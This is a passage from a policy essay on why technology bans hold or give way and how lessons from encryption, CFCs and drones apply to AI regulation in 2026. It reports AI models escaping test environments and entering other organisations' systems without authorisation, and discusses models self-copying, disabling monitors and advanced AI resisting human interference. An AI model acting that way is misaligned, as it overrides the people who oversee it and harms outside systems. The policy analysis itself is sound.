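| Two Anthropic models | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Object |

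No column cleanly separates the bans that gave way from those that held, though the one on substitutes comes closest. Governments phased out CFCs even though many people used them. Defining a ban by purpose doesn't guarantee that it will hold. The FAA did so, but whether a pilot is paid has little to do with how dangerous the flight is.

### How bans give way

Recombinant DNA is the only case in which a ban ended mainly because evidence lowered the estimated risk. Evidence also helped British families with mitochondrial disease, for whom Parliament made an exception after scientific reviews. Nobody showed that encryption was harmless, and American officials were still warning about criminals using it when they dropped the controls.

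The restrictions on encryption and paid drone flights gave way chiefly because lawful uses multiplied and their users organised. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND Corporation study, traces how the American government lost the argument over encryption. In 1979 the National Security Agency and academics agreed on a limited security review of research on codes. That agreement weakened over the next two decades as banks, hospitals and online shops came to need encryption and companies felt shut out of decisions. In 1996 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Vermeer considers that report the beginning of the end of the controls.

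The FAA granted more than 5,000 exemptions for drones, and exemptions became the norm. American encryption licensing was in much the same state by 1999. The Commerce Department's list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 might have grown in the same way, but the department dropped the ban four days later.

Foreign availability seems to have affected when bans ended more than whether they did. People could download strong encryption for most of a decade before the US government relented. European competition pushed NIH to loosen its rules on viral DNA sooner, although the evidence already supported looser rules.

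Only in the encryption case has a proxy threshold gone out of date, because the limit on key length stayed the same while computers got faster. The 14-day limit on embryo research, a proxy for a moral judgement about when an embryo deserves protection, may be the next to go out of date.

Courts pushed officials to act sooner but did not end any of the eight bans. Daniel Bernstein won his case against the export controls four months before the government announced that it would broadly relax them. The judge who sided with the drone pilot Raphael Pirker was overruled within the year, and by then the FAA had begun granting exemptions anyway. In Sweden, a court created the ban on camera drones, and Parliament removed it.

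Three cases differ from the rest. New Orleans and Virginia lifted their bans on facial recognition because they wanted the technology for their own police. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states similarly left the landmine treaty because they now feared invasion and wanted the mines. The Commerce Department lifted its ban on the Anthropic models after the company gave the department much of what it wanted, so the ban worked partly as a bargaining tool.

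### What the lasting limits share

People accept a ban more easily when they can get most of the benefit lawfully. The chemical weapons treaty lets dye makers keep their solvents, refrigerator makers found replacements for CFCs, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can screen their embryos instead of altering them. The exceptions covered people who had no such alternative. CFC inhalers stayed exempt until drug companies had developed another propellant, and Britain allowed mitochondrial donation for women who had no other way to have a healthy child of their own. Facial recognition fits this pattern less well, because New Orleans lifted its ban even though detectives could identify suspects in other ways.

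Rules also tend to last when they restrict what is dangerous and little else. CFCs damage the ozone layer whatever people use them for, so it made sense to ban the chemicals. Chlorine is dangerous as a weapon but useful for treating water, so a ban on chlorine itself would have been unworkable. The bans on long encryption keys and paid drone flights blocked many harmless people, any of whom might have campaigned for repeal.

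An exemption weakens a ban less if its holder has to keep proving that there is no alternative. American strawberry growers had to do this to keep using methyl bromide, but film companies using drones did not.

A ban is more likely to last if violations are easy to detect, or shameful enough that a government will deny them. Air measurements revealed the illegal CFC-11. Lena Trabucco, who studies military law at the University of Copenhagen, contrasts the chemical weapons treaty, which institutions and a taboo have strengthened, with the older rule against bullets that expand inside the body, which she considers fragile because it is weakly enforced. It also helps if leaving has consequences. A country that left the Montreal Protocol would face trade limits, but Finland lost little of material value by leaving the landmine treaty.

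Vermeer puts more weight on whether a technology depends on physical things that inspectors can find and count. This explains much about encryption, which spread as software, but drones and landmines are physical objects and the rules on them gave way too. Software can also be easy to withdraw if one company runs it on its own computers. Anthropic switched off both models worldwide within hours. Nobody could have done that to the encryption program PGP once people had copies.

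### When a ban stops being worth its cost

A simple model shows how a ban can start out sensible and become a mistake without anyone having erred. Suppose that, compared with a good use-based rule, a ban prevents *H* more harm each year, makes people forgo benefits *B*, and costs *C* more to enforce. The ban is the better choice while *H* is greater than *B* + *C*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ban prevents $100 million more harm a year than a use rule would and costs $10 million more to enforce. In the ban's first year (year 0 in the table), people forgo $20 million of benefits. Those benefits grow by 25% a year as inventors find new uses.

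| Year | Benefits forgone (*B*) | Total cost of the ban (*B* + *C*) | Extra harm prevented (*H*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20 million | $30 million | $100 million | Ban |
| 3 | $39 million | $49 million | $100 million | Ban |
| 6 | $76 million | $86 million | $100 million | Ban |
| 7 | $95 million | $105 million | $100 million | Use rule |
| 10 | $186 million | $196 million | $100 million | Use rule |

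The ban stops being worth keeping in year 7. That date is not very sensitive to the size of the harm. If the ban prevented $200 million of harm a year, it would be worth keeping only until year 11, and even $1 billion a year would justify it only until year 18. The growth rate of the forgone benefits matters more. At 10% a year instead of 25%, the original ban would be worth keeping until year 16. If substitutes stopped those benefits from growing at all, it would always be worth keeping.

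The weakest assumption is that the harm stays constant. A technology with more users often causes more accidents and attracts more criminals. If harm also grew by 25% a year, the ban would remain the better choice indefinitely. Most of the routes by which bans give way change one of these quantities. New evidence lowers *H*, new uses raise *B*, and foreign availability lowers *H* because the ban no longer keeps the technology from people who would misuse it.

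Governments do not follow the model closely. People who lose from a ban often know it and can hire lobbyists, while those it protects may never learn that they were in danger, so a ban may be lifted before year 7. A ban that few voters care about may last long after year 7. A ban can also keep costing money after it ends. Vermeer notes that standards written in the 1990s kept an option for weak, exportable encryption, and that in 2015 and 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to this practice.

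### Harm that nobody can undo

The risk of a catastrophe changes the calculation because a government can't correct its mistake afterwards. Suppose that in year 7 officials see a 1 in 100 chance that the technology has a hidden flaw, which would cause a $100 billion disaster if they lifted the ban. The expected loss from lifting it is then $1 billion. Suppose also that a three-year study would show whether the flaw exists. Keeping the ban during the study, in years 7, 8 and 9, would cost about $94 million more than the ordinary harm it would prevent. Waiting is therefore better, as it would be for any chance of a flaw above about 1 in 1,000.

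The answer would be different if officials could stop the damage early. If they would notice the flaw and reimpose the ban after $1 billion of damage, a 1 in 100 chance of that would be an expected loss of $10 million, so they should lift the ban at once and watch carefully.

A good safety record is also weaker evidence against a catastrophe than against ordinary accidents. If a regulator grants 5,000 exemptions and none ends in disaster, a statistical rule of thumb is that the chance of disaster could plausibly be as high as 3 in 5,000 per exemption, or about 1 in 1,700. That risk might be acceptable if the worst outcome were a broken window, but for a $100 billion disaster the expected loss could still be as high as $60 million per exemption.

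This reasoning is dangerous because it can justify banning anything. *Social Control of Technological Risks* describes a few experts who feared that particle accelerators on Long Island and near Geneva might set off a reaction that destroyed the Earth, while others thought this impossible. If the possible loss is the whole Earth, even a tiny, invented probability outweighs any benefit. The probability therefore needs some support beyond the fact that nobody can rule out the disaster.

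A ban can also increase the risk of catastrophe. Recombinant DNA gave researchers new ways to make vaccines, so banning it altogether might have left people less protected in an epidemic. One country's ban does little against a worldwide danger if other countries carry on, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons while the United States dismantled its own.

### Knowing too little, then acting too late

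In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the best-known difficulty in controlling technologies. When a technology is new, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and control is expensive and slow.

Recombinant DNA fits the early half of this dilemma, because the scientists at Asilomar assigned experiments to containment levels with hardly any data. CFCs fit the later half, since they were already in wide use when Molina and Rowland explained the danger in 1974. Governments still got rid of them, so being late made control slow but not impossible. In environmental law, Parson similarly finds the worst delays where scientists have discovered a new way for something to do harm, as they did with CFCs, and fewer delays where a new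 technology does harm in a familiar way. Companies have less room to dispute a danger that is already well understood.

Parson also helps to explain why bans turn into rules about use. He argues that when a technology's harm depends mostly on what people do with it, a rule on the technology itself is hard to pass and may target the wrong thing, so control tends to shift towards use. But users far outnumber producers and are harder to watch, and rules on their behaviour are more likely to restrict their freedom. The FAA had these problems with drone pilots.

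Collingridge's best-known remedy is to make decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling argue in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that writers on responsible innovation recognise this advice but undervalue his other strategies, such as keeping several technical options open. NIH's experience comes close to a test of the advice on correction, since its rules did not change until it added a procedure for revising them.

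The same advice does not always favour permission. A procedure for revision helped governments tighten the Montreal Protocol just as it helped NIH loosen its guidelines. Some decisions also can't be corrected. A government that allows births from edited embryos can later ban them, but the children already born will carry the edits and may pass them on.

### Slow law

The American law professor Gary Marchant attributes the difficulty to what he calls the *pacing problem*. In the collection *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), he argues that science is accelerating while legislatures, agencies and courts are getting slower, so old rules go out of date and some new technologies have no rules at all. He also thinks governments are very unlikely to stop a technology of great economic or military value.

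Key length is a good example of the pacing problem, and San Francisco's accidental ban on phones that recognise their owners is a smaller one. But slow lawmaking can also preserve a ban. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists later learned that about half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts did not allow it, and Congress did not change the law until 1996. The pacing problem is therefore a better guide to whether a ban will become outdated than to whether it will end.

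Law is sometimes early, too. Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used one in war, and European states wrote their treaty against heritable changes before anyone had invented CRISPR editing. *Law, ethics, and the human right to science* objects to the assumption that law always lags behind technology, and suggests Britain's 1990 law on embryos as a test because it relies more on a decision process than on fixed rules. That law handled mitochondrial donation well, but Parliament had to fill a gap on cloned embryos in 2001.

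Marchant's suggested remedies include expiry dates, compulsory reviews and broad principles in place of detailed rules. The cases support broad principles most clearly. For example, the chemical weapons treaty covered the Novichok poisons before its lists named them. Expiry dates favour neither side, as the rules on facial recognition in Virginia and California show.

### Technologies nobody pursued

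Matthijs Maas argues that people forget the technologies nobody built, which challenges the idea that valuable technologies always get built. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Vermeer points out that only ten states have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up.

In his essay for Verfassungsblog, Maas finds that restraint is more likely when development is long and uncertain with no profitable products along the way, when one institution controls the work, and when the public dislikes the idea. Human cloning meets the first and third conditions, and encryption met none of them by the 1990s. CFCs are a serious exception, since they were restricted even though they were profitable, convenient and made by several companies.

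The history of reproductive medicine suggests that public dislike is not enough to keep a technology out of use unless demand for it is also low. In 1971 Leon Kass, who worked on science policy at the National Academy of Sciences, called for political control of research. He treated cloning, the fertilisation of human eggs in a laboratory and genetic engineering as parts of one threat of "human engineering", according to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*. Hardly anyone wanted to be cloned, but millions of couples wanted laboratory fertilisation, and it became ordinary medicine.

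Many of Maas's cases involved no ban, and Maas described the list as preliminary, with many cases needing more analysis. The list is good evidence that new technologies are not inevitable, but weaker evidence that a law could have stopped them.

### Weapons that resist regulation

In *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, the military lawyer Sean Watts (2015) uses six features to judge how easy a weapon is to regulate: effectiveness, novelty, deployment, compatibility with medical treatment, disruptiveness and notoriety. Blinding lasers were new, notorious and not yet in use, and doctors could do little for a burned retina, so it is not surprising that governments banned them quickly. Landmines were notorious too, but armies had relied on them for decades, and the major military powers never joined the treaty banning them.

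Effectiveness is the hardest of the six to apply, because governments disagree about it, as American and Soviet officials did about biological weapons. CNAS's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites nuclear and chemical weapons as the best illustration of when states want arms control. Governments agreed to destroy all their chemical weapons, but those with nuclear weapons have mostly kept them, and nuclear weapons are far more useful for deterring an enemy.

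Uncertainty about a weapon's value can also block a ban. Watts (2016) concluded in *Autonomous weapons* that states would probably not accept a specific ban on these weapons soon, mainly because nobody yet knew how effective they would be. A narrower ban can avoid this problem, as with the laser protocol, which forbids only lasers designed to blind people.

### Moratoria that were supposed to end

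The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the Asilomar case, arguably should not count as a ban that gave way. The scientists who called for it wanted a pause until they could agree on precautions, and they got one. Vermeer thinks scientists observed it partly because they understood that it was temporary. On this view, the moratorium would have failed if it had never ended.

The objection is right that the end of a moratorium is no evidence that bans are futile, but people's willingness to stop for seven months is equally poor evidence that they would have stopped for good. It is more useful to ask whether a moratorium produced what the people who called for it were waiting for. The 1974 pause produced rules but not much knowledge of the risk, since the Falmouth workshop on whether laboratory *E. coli* could become dangerous met 28 months after Asilomar. India's moratorium on drones lasted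 four years and ended in rules that few people could follow.

Scientists have since tried this approach with less tidy results. In January 2012, researchers who were trying to make H5N1 bird flu spread between mammals agreed to pause their work for 60 days, and the pause lasted a year. The American government paused funding for similar experiments from 2014 to 2017, then introduced a new review for them. The risk remained, but officials now had a way to decide which experiments justified it.

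Parson raises a harder doubt about the original moratorium. The experiments went ahead and no disaster followed, but that could mean either that the scientists had judged the risk well or that they had taken a dangerous step and been lucky. Later evidence on K-12 makes luck an unlikely explanation for the lack of disaster in the experiments that NIH allowed most freely. It does much less to show whether the scientists were justified in restarting in 1975, because they did not have that evidence yet.

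Compliance with the moratorium was also not universal. Vermeer quotes Paul Berg's claim that academic and industrial laboratories everywhere observed it. A letter from American biologists did not restrain the secret Soviet weapons programme then getting under way.

A moratorium can also follow permission. South Africa's ethics council published guidelines on heritable genome editing in 2024 and later repealed them. The country's society of human geneticists endorsed a moratorium. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law*, which defends the guidelines, argues that the critics misread the statute and that the geneticists reached their consensus at a meeting that included none of the guidelines' supporters.

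## Rules for AI models and rules for AI applications

Legislators can regulate AI in several ways. A *model-level rule* applies to building, holding or releasing an AI model, whatever people later do with it. An *application-level rule* applies to a particular use, such as hiring, policing or medical diagnosis. An *entity-based rule*, like Anthropic's promises after the June 2026 suspension, applies to the developer. Some campaigners want governments to halt the most advanced AI development.

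### The case for regulating uses

Andreessen Horowitz, an American venture capital firm, is among the most prominent supporters of application-level rules. Writing for the firm in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025) notes that the law punishes people who attack others with hammers and does not tell factories how to make hammers. He also points out that American law left the internet's basic protocols alone and held websites and users responsible for what they did. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal when people commit them with AI, so he would train prosecutors before writing new rules for developers. He thinks model-level rules would mostly help large companies, which can afford the lawyers.

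Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the teaching organisation fast.ai, argues that a model is only a file of numbers until somebody builds it into a product. He would regulate the products and let anyone release a model. He also fears that licences for model building would concentrate power in a few companies and governments. A 2026 article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* argues that people can copy a released model at almost no cost, so licences would burden only the companies that obey them. It proposes scaling duties to the risk of each use.

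The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety is not a property of a model. A model can write the same polite bank email for a bank employee or a swindler, and it has no information about which one is asking. The essay *How should AI be regulated?*, which draws on their work, describes Andrew Ng's comparison of a model to an electric motor. The same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and Ng would regulate those products.

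Some of these people have money at stake. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies that model-level rules would burden, and it helped fund a political group that campaigned against a sponsor of New York's AI law. Howard runs a company that builds on freely available models, and Ng invests in start-ups. But Narayanan and Kapoor reached a similar view as academics at Princeton University, so the argument should be judged on its merits.

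### Harm before anyone uses the model

The usual argument for rules on AI models is that some harms come before any use that a law could regulate. Training a model sets the values of billions of numbers, called *weights*, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. Someone who steals the weights can ignore the developer's safeguards. A developer that publishes them cannot take them back, and other people can remove the safeguards with a little more training.

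A model can also do damage while its developer is still testing it. In 2026 Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI also disclosed tests in which models went beyond their test environments. An application-level rule would not have helped, because no customer was using the models. Computer crime laws also fit poorly, because they mostly punish people who break in on purpose.

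Legislators have mostly used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models a model-level rule covers. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend it as a first filter because developers can estimate it before training starts, outsiders can check it, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. They do not think compute alone should determine what precautions a developer must take.

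### Rules on the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, proposes regulating large AI developers and giving less weight to models and uses. A law would cover a company once its yearly spending on AI research or computing passed a set amount. The company could then have duties that don't concern the properties of any model, such as guarding secret training methods or watching for employees who might sabotage safety systems. American law already regulates banks and insurers this way because their products change quickly.

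Ball and Ramakrishnan object that application-level rules also slow development, because they raise the cost of using AI for every business that adopts it. Their main objection to model-level rules is that nobody has found a good way to measure how dangerous a model is. Their example is OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI trained it to reason at length before answering, so it performed better when it had more computing power to do so. Its small version, o1-mini, beat many much larger models at coding, yet almost certainly took too little training compute to reach the threshold that California's legislature had just approved.

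They also list questions that a law on training compute would have to settle:

- whether to count the computing that went into generating artificial training data;
- whether to count a failed training run twice when the developer restarts it;
- how to treat a model that keeps learning after its release;
- whether a law should cover a small model if a larger, covered model designed it.

Ball and Ramakrishnan think states would answer these questions differently, and that companies would try to stay just below the threshold. They do not claim that the questions are unanswerable.

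The weakness of their own proposal is that spending is also a proxy. Spending tracks danger well as long as dangerous AI requires a huge budget, and they estimate that only five to ten American companies now work at the frontier. But a rule based on spending would miss a small company that copied a frontier model cheaply, or somebody who stole one.

### Proposals to halt the most advanced work

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a worldwide halt. They say developers grow a model by training it and do not design its goals, so they cannot be sure what it will end up pursuing. In their view, an AI much more capable than people would probably pursue something other than human welfare, and would have both good reason and the ability to stop people from interfering. Because nobody could correct the mistake afterwards, they think researchers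 would have to succeed on the first attempt, which they say no new field of engineering has done. They propose an international treaty to monitor all collections of advanced AI chips above a certain size, which could be as low as eight of the best chips of 2024.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit group, published a shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing AI that far outperforms people at almost every mental task until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that the work can be done safely. That would be a moratorium, but unlike the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA, the statement names no meeting or committee to decide whether the conditions have been met.

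Critics of a halt mostly reject the premise that AI is likely to become uncontrollable, or doubt that a halt could be enforced. If the premise is wrong, a halt would sacrifice medical and scientific advances to prevent an unlikely disaster. Even if it is right, a halt that only some countries observed might leave the most dangerous technology to the others.

### The law in December 2026

| Rule | What brings someone under it | Main duties | Status |
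|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Supplying such a model in the EU; heavier duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation; for the largest models also testing, security and incident reports | In force since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | The purpose of the system, such as choosing job applicants | Risk management, record keeping and human oversight | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
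| California's SB 1047 | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million | Safety plan, ability to shut down, no release at unreasonable risk | Vetoed in 2024 |
| California's SB 53 | Training a model with more than 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | Similar, with incident reports within 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
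| White House Accord | Six companies signed it | Internal controls, auditors and board oversight | Voluntary |

The European Union regulates both AI models and their applications in one law, but the rules for applications have been delayed. The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect on schedule in August 2025. The EU can now fine the providers of these models up to 3% of worldwide revenue, according to Enterprise DNA, a training company. The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but governments and the European Parliament agreed to postpone them. Rules for systems used to sort job applicants or assess credit now start on 2 December 2027, and rules for AI inside products such as medical devices start on 2 August 2028. The technical standards on how to comply were late, and thousands of businesses that only use AI would have had to follow them.

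The duties on models also have problems. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that this duty depends on how one reads a single definition. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service for sharing programming code, and LawAI thinks uncertainty about the definition may be part of the reason.

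California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that a law on the largest models could give the public false confidence because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks, and all developers the law covers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's legislature had passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, which would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators replace most of it with text close to California's.

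The federal government has tried to override state AI laws, which lawyers call *pre-emption*, without offering much to replace them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on such laws. A 2026 White House framework would also override them without creating a regulator, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), a machine-written summary. In June 2026 a draft from two House members proposed to stop states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, and in return to require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. One safety group thought the draft did far too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

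The resulting FRONTIER Act ties a developer's duties to its size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

Senate negotiators considered a much stronger rule. Their draft would have let the government block the release of unsafe models and let the company challenge the decision in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The right to go to court would have supplied the legal process that the June suspension lacked. The talks had stopped by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

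On the same day, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of independent board members to oversee all of this. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

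In December the companies agreed that each would form its safety team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). The government's separate scheme for testing models before release is harder to judge, because officials have kept it confidential. In September a group of campaigners used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask Trump to publish it.

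### How fast a compute threshold ages

Key length became a bad proxy because computers got faster. Training compute has the opposite problem, since developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, an ability that takes *C* operations today will take *C* / 6^*t* operations after *t* years. The table applies this rate to a model that needs slightly more than 10^26 operations in year 0. Its last column uses a limit from a draft treaty that researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute published in November 2025.

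| Year | Operations needed for the same ability | Above California's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above the draft treaty's 10^24? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^24 | No | No | Yes |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^23 | No | No | No |

At that rate, the compute needed for a given ability halves about every four and a half months, whereas a key of fixed length lost half its strength about every 18 months. A compute threshold therefore goes out of date roughly four times as fast as the old limits on keys. Lowering the threshold tenfold, from California's to Europe's, offsets only about 15 months of this decline in the compute needed.

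The sixfold figure is an estimate, and progress could slow. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, gave direct evidence of the problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of training operations had usually been too high.

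This weakens only part of California's law. The duty to publish a report with each new model applies only to models above the threshold, so it would miss those Claude models. But the duty to publish a safety framework falls on the company, and a company that has trained even one model above 10^26 has to comply. The company-level rules have a gap too, since a start-up with billions from investors but few sales would escape the heavier duties.

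Thresholds can also cover too many models. As chips get cheaper, more companies can afford a training run that used to be exceptional, and regulators end up watching ordinary models. By the middle of 2025, Epoch AI, a research group, had counted more than 30 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The AI Act lets the European Commission raise or lower the threshold and add individual models below it. A company above the threshold can argue that its model is not risky. California's technology department must recommend updates each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them.

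### Where AI resembles encryption and where it resembles CFCs

AI is most like encryption once somebody has published a model's weights, because people can then copy the model as freely as they copied PGP. Chinese companies release models that are only some months behind the best American ones. More than a billion people use AI, nearly all of them lawfully, and businesses depend on it as online shops came to depend on strong encryption. More than a hundred technology companies asked the American government in July 2026 not to restrict downloadable models, according to *The Rules Always Arrive Late* (2026), a blog post by the software company Seekr.

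The most advanced models look more like CFCs in the 1980s. A handful of companies make these models, using chips that very few factories can produce and data centres that draw as much electricity as a city. Most of these companies keep their best models on their own computers. Governments could also limit trade, as the Montreal Protocol did, by allowing chip sales only to countries that accept the rules. The United States already restricts chip sales to China.

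These two descriptions apply to the same ability at different times. Suppose a model costs $100 million in computing to train, the minimum used in SB 1047. With sixfold efficiency gains each year, an equally capable model would cost about $17 million a year later and $2.8 million the year after that, even if chips got no cheaper. An ability that only a few companies can build this year may be within reach of hundreds of companies and universities in two years. Nothing like air measurements will reveal them, because a small training run looks like any other work in a data centre.

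A rule on the most advanced models can therefore control an ability for a few years at most, unless it also stops the research that makes training cheaper. The treaty proposed in November 2025 would restrict such research for this reason. That would require a kind of control that the American government failed to achieve in the 1980s and 1990s, when it tried to keep academic research on cryptography under review.

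A delay of two years can still be valuable. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used a shorter delay to get software repaired. Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what defenders can do in that time. Programmers can repair many software flaws within weeks, but nobody can develop and distribute vaccines against a range of engineered diseases that quickly.

### The positions and the earlier cases

Perault's history is selective. Hammer factories need no license, but the Montreal Protocol forbade factories to make CFCs, whatever their use, and NIH told laboratories how to contain recombinant bacteria long before anyone sold a product made from them. American drones must now broadcast their identity in flight. Regulators have tended to control how people make a thing when it could do harm before it is put to its intended use, or regardless of that use. That description fits a model that breaks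 out of a test but not a chatbot that gives poor legal advice.

Application-level rules work best where officials can see the use and the damage is ordinary, as with most paid drone flights. But the police in New Orleans hid their use of facial recognition for years, and a person who uses AI to plan an attack has more reason to hide it. Europe's postponements also suggest that application-level rules are more burdensome than their supporters say. They apply to many more businesses than model-level rules do, so more people have a reason to ask for a delay.

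The chemical weapons treaty suggests a way for model-level rules to use an imperfect proxy, because its tonnage limits mainly determine which factories inspectors visit. SB 53 and the AI Act similarly use compute to identify the developers who must test and report. If their thresholds go out of date, the government loses some information. The draft treaty to halt AI instead uses compute as the line between legal and illegal, as France did with the length of encryption keys when it set a limit of 40 bits.

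Testing before release has a limit that NIH did not face. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), no regulator can certify a model for every tool it might use, since some of those tools do not exist yet. The commentary recommends continuous checks on how a model behaves in use. Such checks would suit models that their developers still run, but would not help with published weights or with a model that had already caused a catastrophe.

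Entity-based rules have worked best when a few companies dominate an industry. Small factories broke the ban on CFCs long after the big producers had stopped making them. The same could happen with AI as costs fall, so entity-based rules suit the most advanced models but do little about models two years behind them.

A halt has some points in its favour, since nobody's livelihood yet depends on superintelligence, just as no army depended on blinding lasers when governments banned them. There are also few producers, and the harm that Yudkowsky and Soares fear would justify holding off until the evidence is better. But blinding lasers are a distinct device with little military value, whereas businesses want today's AI models, which are improving step by step towards the system that a halt would forbid. Several companies say they mean to build that system. The Soviet Union's secret germ weapons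 show that a government may break a ban if it thinks its rivals are cheating. A halt would need inspectors with access to data centres in the United States and China, and governments have not come close to agreeing to this. At a ministerial meeting in September 2026, all the G20 countries, including China and the United States, endorsed non-binding principles favouring light regulation by sector.

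### Drafting a narrow ban

Lawyers who advise technology companies object on practical grounds that most proposals for a halt define the ban by its outcome. Under a law against "AI that could cause human extinction", a developer could not know before training whether it was about to break the law. Its lawyers would argue that its system could not cause extinction, and a court could not prove them wrong until it was too late. Recent history gives the objection some support, since SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would both have forbidden releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and neither clause became law.

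Precise wording alone does not solve the problem. The American ban on assault weapons, in force from 1994 to 2004, identified many rifles by features such as a bayonet mount. Manufacturers removed the features and kept selling similar rifles. The feature test was easy to apply, but the features had little to do with how many people a gunman could shoot.

The chemical weapons treaty avoids both failures by combining a ban on a purpose with lists that its members can amend. Legislators have begun to base AI rules on purpose. In 2025 Texas dropped a broad bill on high-risk uses, HB 1709, and passed a narrower law against developing or deploying AI with the intent to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully, among other things. When the EU postponed its high-risk rules, it also agreed to prohibit AI systems for making child sexual abuse images or sexual images of people without their consent.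 Bans like these should last because they block almost no lawful users.

Rules for AI applications would not address the harms that worry supporters of model-level rules. Developers at the frontier all have peaceful purposes, so a test of purpose would clear almost every dangerous model. The amount of chlorine someone holds is evidence of what it is for, but nothing about a general-purpose model is similar evidence of its purpose.

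A ban on a capability comes closer. It might forbid releasing a model that substantially helps a person with ordinary laboratory training make a disease that could kill thousands. Developers already test for abilities like this under their own safety policies. Such a ban would leave almost all users alone, but experts would argue about what counts as substantial help, and the government would have to specify the tests and revise them often. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that legislators can do this yet, because researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them.

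A ban on conduct may be easier to write. Nobody has a lawful need for a model that breaks into strangers' computers, copies itself to machines its developer does not control, or switches off the software that monitors it. The six companies in the White House Accord promised controls to ensure that their models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. A statute could turn this promise into a duty to stop such a model, report it, and keep it off until an independent examiner agrees that the fault is gone. A law that required a guarantee against any such behavior would forbid every advanced model, for the same reason that a rule against all jailbreaks would. Victims would often notice violations, but a model that hid its copying well might escape detection, and the most serious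 accidents could go unseen.

### Companies that pause by themselves

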